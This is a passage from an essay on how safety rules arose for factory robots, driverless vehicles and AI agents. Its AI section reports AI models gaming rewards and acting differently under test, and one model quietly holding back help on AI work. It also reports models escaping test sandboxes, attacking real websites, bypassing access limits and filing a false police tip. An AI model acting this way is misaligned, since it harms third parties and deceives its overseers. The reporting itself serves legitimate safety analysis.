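Williams's family won what was then the largest personal injury award in Michigan, which gave robot makers a strong financial reason to take notice. But the trade association had apparently begun its standard the year before, so the verdict may have sped up that work but can't have prompted it.

Workers' compensation law protected Ford from the lawsuit, so the family sued Litton, the robot's maker, which settled for less than the jury's award. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them out unless the lock-out was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. Makers therefore had good reason to want a standard that spelled out their customers' duties, while employers, who controlled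 access to the robots, had less to fear from the courts.

American regulators mostly gave advice. NIOSH investigated the 1984 death quickly but could only ask companies to follow its recommendations, and in 2017 its director, John Howard, said that there was still little government guidance on using robots safely around people. Japan relied more on law, and its Ministry of Labour's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972) now has a section on industrial robots. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that the ordinance's technical protections differed from those in Japan's industrial standards. They also found that most accidents still happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection, so the binding rule had not solved the problem that NIOSH described in 1984.

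Unions seem to have had more influence over jobs than over safeguards. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that industries more exposed to computer-controlled tools cut production jobs between 1970 and 2010, but that union members escaped the losses. At the Michigan die-casting company, union representatives told NIOSH that they considered robots essential for competing with foreign manufacturers. Unions may have pressed for safeguards in other factories, but they do not appear to have led the work on R15.06.

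So the American rule came mainly from the trade association, though it was responding to accidents and probably to the threat of lawsuits. The association is now part of the Association for Advancing Automation, which has more than 1,400 members. The Robot Report lists them as manufacturers, component suppliers, system integrators, users, universities, research groups and consultants. The list does not include unions, although most of the people robots have killed were factory workers.

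## Driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis travel among people who never agreed to be near them, unlike factory robots, which can be fenced off from workers. The U.S. Defense Department wanted driverless supply trucks and combat vehicles, so it paid for the contests that trained many of the engineers behind these taxis. But companies were the first to use driverless vehicles regularly on a large scale, starting in mines, and most of the safety rules came from engineers' associations and civilian regulators.

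### The desert races

In its defence law for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal of making one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. A year earlier, Congress had allowed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the former ARPA) to award cash prizes. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had used this power to speed up work on autonomous ground vehicles.

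On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a route through the Mojave Desert. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and the best travelled about 7 miles. DARPA nevertheless called the event a success (DARPA, 2004) and announced the next race the day after it (DARPA, 2014).

| Contest | Course | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2004** | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | Nobody finished |
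| **October 2005** | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five of 23 finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit; Stanford won in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| **November 2007** | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with other traffic | $2 million | Six of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon and General Motors won |

The safety rules for the 2005 race barred anyone from riding in the vehicles and required each one to carry a government-issued emergency stop. DARPA staff drove behind each vehicle and could stop it by radio. The race was unusually open for a military project, because every team had to submit a technical paper, which DARPA published. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the race, plus the prize. Teams could not charge their expenses to government contracts, so sponsors such as Volkswagen and Red Bull helped pay for the cars.

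DARPA expected both military and commercial uses. Oshkosh, which makes trucks for the armed forces, had adapted its entry's technology to an Army supply truck by January 2006. But the armed forces missed Congress's goal for 2015 by a wide margin. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford team's leader, and engineers from rival teams, and started a driverless car project in 2009. The project is now Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. One 2005 team had built a rotating laser scanner and was looking for military customers for it. Velodyne, the company owned by the scanner's inventor, went on to supply much of the driverless car industry.

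### Trucks in the mines

Mining companies were working on driverless trucks before the races ended. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, began a trial at a Chilean copper mine in 2005. Codelco, the mine's owner, put the trucks into commercial service in January 2008, and Rio Tinto did the same at an Australian iron-ore mine later that year (Komatsu, 2018). Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a driver until 2020, and the U.S. Army was still testing driverless supply trucks around that time.

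Mines deployed driverless vehicles first because a mine's owner controls the site. The owner decides who may enter, which routes the trucks take and what equipment every other vehicle carries, and can rebuild roads that are difficult for the trucks. A taxi company controls only its own cars, and an army may control even less, since an enemy can block its route or jam its satellite signals. Mining trucks are still dangerous. A haul truck can carry 360 tonnes and weighs over 250 tonnes empty, according to Leung, Hill and Melkumyan (2023), in *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining*, so a loaded one weighs as much as about 300 cars.

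Mines also had a strong financial motive. Summer temperatures in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region, regularly exceed 40°C, and companies fly workers in. Leung and colleagues cite a report that Rio Tinto's operating costs had fallen by 13 per cent since it adopted driverless haulage.

In 2015, Western Australia published what it described as the world's first safety code for driverless mining machines. Mine operators, manufacturers and the state regulator wrote it together over 18 months, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Autonomous safety code a world first*. The department's code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), recommends keeping driverless trucks apart from staffed vehicles where possible, controlling access to their area and considering separate roads for light vehicles. It also recommends that the machines shut down safely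 if part of the system fails. Mines may use other methods that are at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what a company should have known.

The method works like a factory fence, but the enclosed area can include a whole road network, and people still have to enter it. Before the code appeared, a driverless truck collided with a water cart and slightly injured the cart's driver. Regulators quoted by PACE Today blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The cart had equipment to monitor the trucks' paths, but its driver did not know where the truck was about to go.

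### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates air crashes, published a detailed reconstruction:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's radar detected her. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each switch discarded her earlier positions, so the software could not work out that she was crossing.
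- **1.2 seconds before:** The software predicted a collision but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason.
- **0.2 seconds before:** The car sounded a warning and began to slow down. It hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The car was travelling at about 19 metres a second when it detected her, so it had over 100 metres to stop. Hard braking would have stopped it in less than 30. Even with 1.2 seconds left, immediate hard braking would have cut its impact speed to below 20 miles an hour.

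Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was watching a television programme on her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and failing to guard against operator complacency, which also affected Patriot crews. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

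### Four standards

No part of Uber's car had to break for this accident to happen, which was a problem for a safety standard based on faults. The industry now uses four main documents, each of which deals with a different question:

| Document | Who wrote it | First published | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE J3016** | Committee of SAE International, an engineers' association | 2014 | Who is driving, the person or the system? |
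| **ISO 26262** | International committee, largely of carmakers and suppliers | 2011 | What happens if something in the electronics or software goes wrong? |
| **ISO 21448** | International committee, largely of carmakers and suppliers | 2019, as a preliminary version | What happens if everything works as designed but the design can't cope? |
| **UL 4600** | Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon drafted it; a committee of UL, a product-testing organisation, revised and approved it | 2020 | Why should anyone believe the vehicle is safe? |

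The SAE levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Steers, or controls speed | Drives continuously |
| **2** | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Stays fully engaged in driving |
| **3** | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when asked |
| **4** | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Rides as a passenger within those circumstances |
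| **5** | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

The levels describe how a company intends its system to work, not how safe the car is. A Level 4 prototype is therefore still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel. The level also affects a company's legal duties, because American crash-reporting rules are lighter for Level 2. A company can keep a capable system at that level by telling drivers to stay engaged.

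ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (1 to 3). Adding the three scores gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 requires the strictest development work, called level D, while 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality control. A common fault that could kill someone, but that an attentive driver could almost always correct, scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. If there is no driver and nobody else can correct the fault, the score becomes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or level D. Mining companies use much the same approach for driverless trucks, since both derive from the general industrial standard IEC 61508. *Trust and Safety* (2021), a chapter on Australian robotics, describes how mining companies use IEC 61508.

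ISO 21448 covers accidents like the one in Tempe. Developers look for "triggering conditions", such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle where there is no crossing, that make a correctly working system behave dangerously. They then redesign the system or restrict where it can drive. They must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, though testing cannot prove that they have found them all.

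UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Uber, for example, might have had to claim that its car would yield to people crossing the road anywhere, explain how, and supply test results. The standard lists many hazards that the safety case must address, and someone independent of the developers must assess the safety case. Companies must also keep checking the argument against what happens on the road. But the standard sets no minimum score for safe driving, so two companies can both comply even if their cars pose very different levels of risk.

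No American law required companies to follow any of these standards when they were published. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles, so Uber did not need anything like an airliner's safety certificate before testing on public roads.

### The duty to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued the first lasting federal rule aimed at these systems in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. The rule, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), required companies to report crashes, originally within a day if they were serious.

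The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), allows five days. It applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash had one of these results:

- a death, or an injury that sent someone to hospital
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag going off
- a tow-away, if the company's vehicle had a system at Level 3 or above

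Companies must file monthly reports on many of the less serious crashes of Level 3 to 5 vehicles, including any likely to have caused over $1,000 in property damage. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of this information, but companies can ask it to withhold some of the details an outside engineer would most want to see: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written narrative.

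The 2025 amendment to the crash-reporting order removed the requirement to report Level 2 crashes when the only serious result was a vehicle being towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but argued that regulators needed more data on Level 2 systems. The order covers only crashes, while aviation's confidential reporting system collects near misses.

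### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but here it seriously worsened her injuries.

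Cruise employees met regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, though many people at the company already knew about it. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had meant to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

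California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. The penalties came later:

- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
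- a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report to influence a federal investigation

These add up to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits and regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, although it also cited growing competition and the expense of expanding.

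### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has the best statistical case for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

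Waymo produced these figures itself. Under its published method, it divides the number of crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by miles driven. For human drivers it uses police crash records and mileage from the same areas, adjusted for where its taxis drive. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

That last adjustment is reasonable, but it favours Waymo. In an invented example, police record 3 injury crashes per million miles and miss a quarter of the true total, which is therefore 4. If Waymo's rate is 0.72, it is 82 per cent lower than the adjusted figure and 76 per cent lower than the police figure. Waymo's rate is lower with or without the adjustment, which changes only the size of its advantage.

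An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the general conclusion. It examined about 50 million miles of Waymo driving. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, or about 64 crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had about 203. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it varied by city. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

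There is much less evidence on deaths alone. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles also keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current cars.

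### Off the freeways

Freeways probably make up a small share of Waymo's record, because it began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. In May 2026 its cars had trouble with construction zones there. California restricted the service, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

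Waymo again paused all its driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

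Driverless vehicles can have a low crash rate and still be banned from freeways, because crash statistics measure how often harm has happened on average, while regulators also have to deal with specific faults that could soon kill road workers. Federal officials have similar worries. In July the head of NHTSA told the industry to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road.

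Waymo has also issued several recalls, which for a driverless car usually means a software update and a public filing. One in 2024 followed crashes in which two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. Another, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. Carscoops reported that by 30 November 2026 Waymo had issued two more on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

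### Disclosure on public roads

Companies that tested driverless cars on public roads probably had to disclose more than a military programme would have. Outsiders can read a second-by-second account of Uber's crash and search a federal database of later crashes. The Pentagon has not said how many autonomous weapons it has reviewed. The American armed forces keep their internal safety investigations confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, although they release some separate legal investigations. No army has run driverless vehicles among civilians on a scale close to Waymo's, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

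Companies disclosed more because outsiders could observe their failures, not because they were franker. Cruise left out the most damaging fact about its crash, and regulators learned of it because several agencies were investigating. In Austin, Texas, the school district had cameras on its buses and reported Waymo's violations itself. A military convoy on a closed range would have far fewer independent witnesses.

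The example of mining suggests that operating on public roads matters more for openness than commercial ownership does. Companies own mine trucks too, but Leung and colleagues write that mining companies, government regulators or both review safety incidents. The public has no equivalent of NHTSA's database for these trucks. The military was open when it had reason to be. For example, DARPA published the racing teams' designs to encourage them to learn from one another.

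Even on public roads, disclosure depends on what the rules cover. The federal order did not require Waymo to report how its cars behaved in the construction zone in November, because they had not hit anything. California could act anyway because Waymo needs the state's permission to drive there.

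## AI agents and the developers' own safety rules

AI agents do most of their work on computers, where bystanders and cameras can't record their mistakes, so most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that build them. These companies were also among the first to use agents, and they wrote the first safety rules for advanced AI models before any law required them to.

### Who uses agents

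Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 "tool calls" by customers who had connected their own software to Claude, the company's family of AI models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. It estimated that:

- nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent
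- 73 per cent had a person involved in some way
- 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions
- 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer

The 73 per cent is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The 0.8 per cent still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The study counted actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edited files a hundred times counted a hundred times, which probably inflated software's share. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security exercises.

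A study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026 (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). Software and IT accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. AISI's summary of the research, *How are AI Agents used?*, adds that the number of tool packages able to make payments grew from 46 to over 1,200 in a year. Downloading a tool is not the same as using it, but this weakness is unrelated to those of Anthropic's study, and both studies found that software dominates.

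OpenAI's data show who within the software world went first. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of people using Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work, and ChatGPT, its chatbot. The figures are for June 2026, and tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces:

| | Individuals | Outside organisations | OpenAI staff |
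|---|---|---|---|
| **Active users who used Codex** | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| **Codex's share of output tokens** | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| **Codex users who ran several agents at once** | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

The shift at OpenAI went well beyond programmers. Its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. By early April Codex produced about 20 per cent of their output, and within another month about 75 per cent. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since its staff have unlimited use of the models and plenty of training. But they found that outside organisations now use agents much as OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, which suggests that OpenAI's staff were roughly six months to a year ahead.

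AI developers were therefore among the first to deploy their own product. Of the earlier cases, only driverless taxis are similar, because Waymo runs the cars it equips, whereas Unimation sold its robots to General Motors and IBM built computers for the Air Force. A company that relies on its own agents will notice many of their faults before customers do. It may also get used to faults that its expert staff can easily work around.

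### Habits from software engineering

Software was a fairly safe place to start using AI agents because programmers can run code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Their existing safety habits also suited agents.

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a permission prompt to ask the user to approve each action. Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that they may just be attempting harder tasks.

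Human monitoring worked badly for the Patriot crews, and the data don't show whether anyone was paying attention during the other 91 per cent of turns. Anthropic argues that the law should not require a human to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position because it sells autonomous AI, but the Vincennes disaster supports it, since the ship's captain approved the missile launch.

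Another habit was to have somebody else check the work. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, offers an agent that cannot merge its own changes into a project, according to TinyFish, a company that sells web agents. Clark and Wilson took this principle, called separation of duty, from accountants in 1987.

Programmers also run untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage, and keep old versions so they can roll back a bad change. Anthropic has applied rollback to a model. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, engineers noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an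 earlier copy.

These habits work less well outside software, because nobody can roll back an email or a payment the way they can roll back code. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for engineers, Osmani (2026) recommends less autonomy where risk is high and asks what checks would justify each level.

### Frameworks, tests and system cards

Software engineers normally know what a program is for, but a new AI model may have abilities that nobody planned. Developers therefore added practices of their own. The main one is the safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it must have. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. A framework works roughly like this:

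1. The developer names an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold and tests whether the model reaches it. To test hacking, for example, it may ask the model to steal a protected piece of data from a simulated network.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, it must add specified protections before release.

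Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, a system that grew partly out of the containment rules adopted after Asilomar. Looking for hazards before release also resembles system safety. Like the Air Force's 1962 missile specification, the frameworks mostly rank hazards by potential severity, because nobody has useful failure rates for catastrophes that haven't happened.

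In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protection before establishing that the model needed it. The protections made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons of mass destruction. In *Claude 4 You*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises AI companies, agreed with the decision, arguing that a model should already have the protections if it might soon need them.

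Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and a smaller model covered dangerous abilities and cheating on tasks. For the first time, it also included a detailed assessment of whether the models had unintended goals or habits. Later that year, Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot risk report that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage. The report resembled the safety case needed to meet UL 4600 for driverless cars, but no similar standard specified what the argument had to cover.

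An AI model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, a difficulty with no real equivalent in aircraft parts or factory robots. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a passage about this in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had tested whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone, but did not report the full results. The model's responses often mentioned that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the model's behaviour in the tests to be representative of a real situation.

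System cards have also let outsiders object to a developer's choices. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would quietly give less effective help with some work on developing advanced AI. According to a passage quoted by Willison, this would affect an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. Developers complained, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The complaints succeeded within days, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction.

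### From company policy to law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied that detail in a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to writing a framework, running tests and reporting on each model, much as the leading developers were already doing. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but companies that sign have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

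California took longer to reach a similar result. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked experts for advice, and they emphasised transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, which largely required things the company already did.

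| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| **Safety framework** | Developer must publish it and follow it | Developer must follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| **New models** | Public report at release | Report to the AI Office |
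| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Europe gives its regulator more information than the public gets, while California relies more on publication. Both let developers set many of their own thresholds. Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. The law made these promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it, alongside its existing policy.

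SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Most of the incidents developers disclosed in 2026 probably fell outside this definition.

### Decisions to hold models back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. For a successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic put the number of organisations at about 200 in 15 countries, Tech Jack Solutions later reported.

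A company can attract customers by calling its product too dangerous to sell, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger justified caution, even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

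On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Less than a week later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the U.S. government had intervened and Anthropic's models had gone offline. Government sources blamed the speed of the technology and personality clashes for what the article called "a blunt instrument". The models later came back online. A developer's release decision is therefore not always final. In aviation, the regulator delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers but can still refuse the certificate. AI developers, by contrast, had no certificate to apply for and no settled procedure specifying what evidence would satisfy the government.

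In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

This is good evidence that a developer can put its test results ahead of its commercial interests, at least for a while. The commercial loss was limited, since OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests itself, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision was or whether a competitor would have released the same model.

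### Agents on real websites

The more serious failures came during testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an exercise connected to the internet. The models had been told that everything was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

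Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but the search missed some of the runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

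AISI, a UK government tester, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A company's contractor and a public body thus had similar accidents with similar models, which fits the hazard explanation better than the adopter explanation.

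The company attributed its own incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models. They seem to have explained away signs that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. Nuclear engineers had long used several independent barriers to avoid that weakness. Its new rules for outside testers add more layers:

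- Testers must check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, and ask the model to try to escape under close supervision.
- They must check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for another way to finish it.
- Prompts must say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor must watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

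In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which were less serious. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around a token or fee requirement that protected some data. Models also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

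The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

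Anthropic was more forthcoming than Cruise, which left the worst part of its crash out of its reports. But a legal deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would not have helped the police much, because a company that searches its records slowly can meet it and still report an incident months after it happened. In this case, the police site's own spam filter prevented the harm.

### Knowledge, speed and competition

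The case for letting developers write the rules rests largely on what they know. Only Anthropic could have searched those 481 million transcripts. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on, an experiment an outsider could hardly have attempted. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment gave developers a specific reason to remove flawed tasks from training.

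Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic had a safety framework before coding agents were in wide use, whereas the robot industry published its first standard 25 years after the first Unimate. Anthropic also drew up new rules for testers within about a month of its July disclosure.

But Anthropic's own account shows how speed can undermine its checks. By spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be right. Anthropic deserves credit for the freeze and for publishing these details, but the people who decided how much checking was enough worked for a company racing to release better models.

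Customers could provide some outside pressure. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can reward safer developers, though they accept that markets alone cannot protect the public. A buyer comparing two products has little reason to consider harm to third parties. The Philadelphia police, for example, were not party to the test that sent them a false tip, which could have wasted their time.

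Competition is harder for one company to deal with, because a developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary rules are therefore weakest when following them would lose a developer the most business. In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry as soon as possible.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, did little to change this. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore keep every promise and still release a model that a competitor would have held back. Google, Meta, the United States and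 China did not sign.

### Researchers who left

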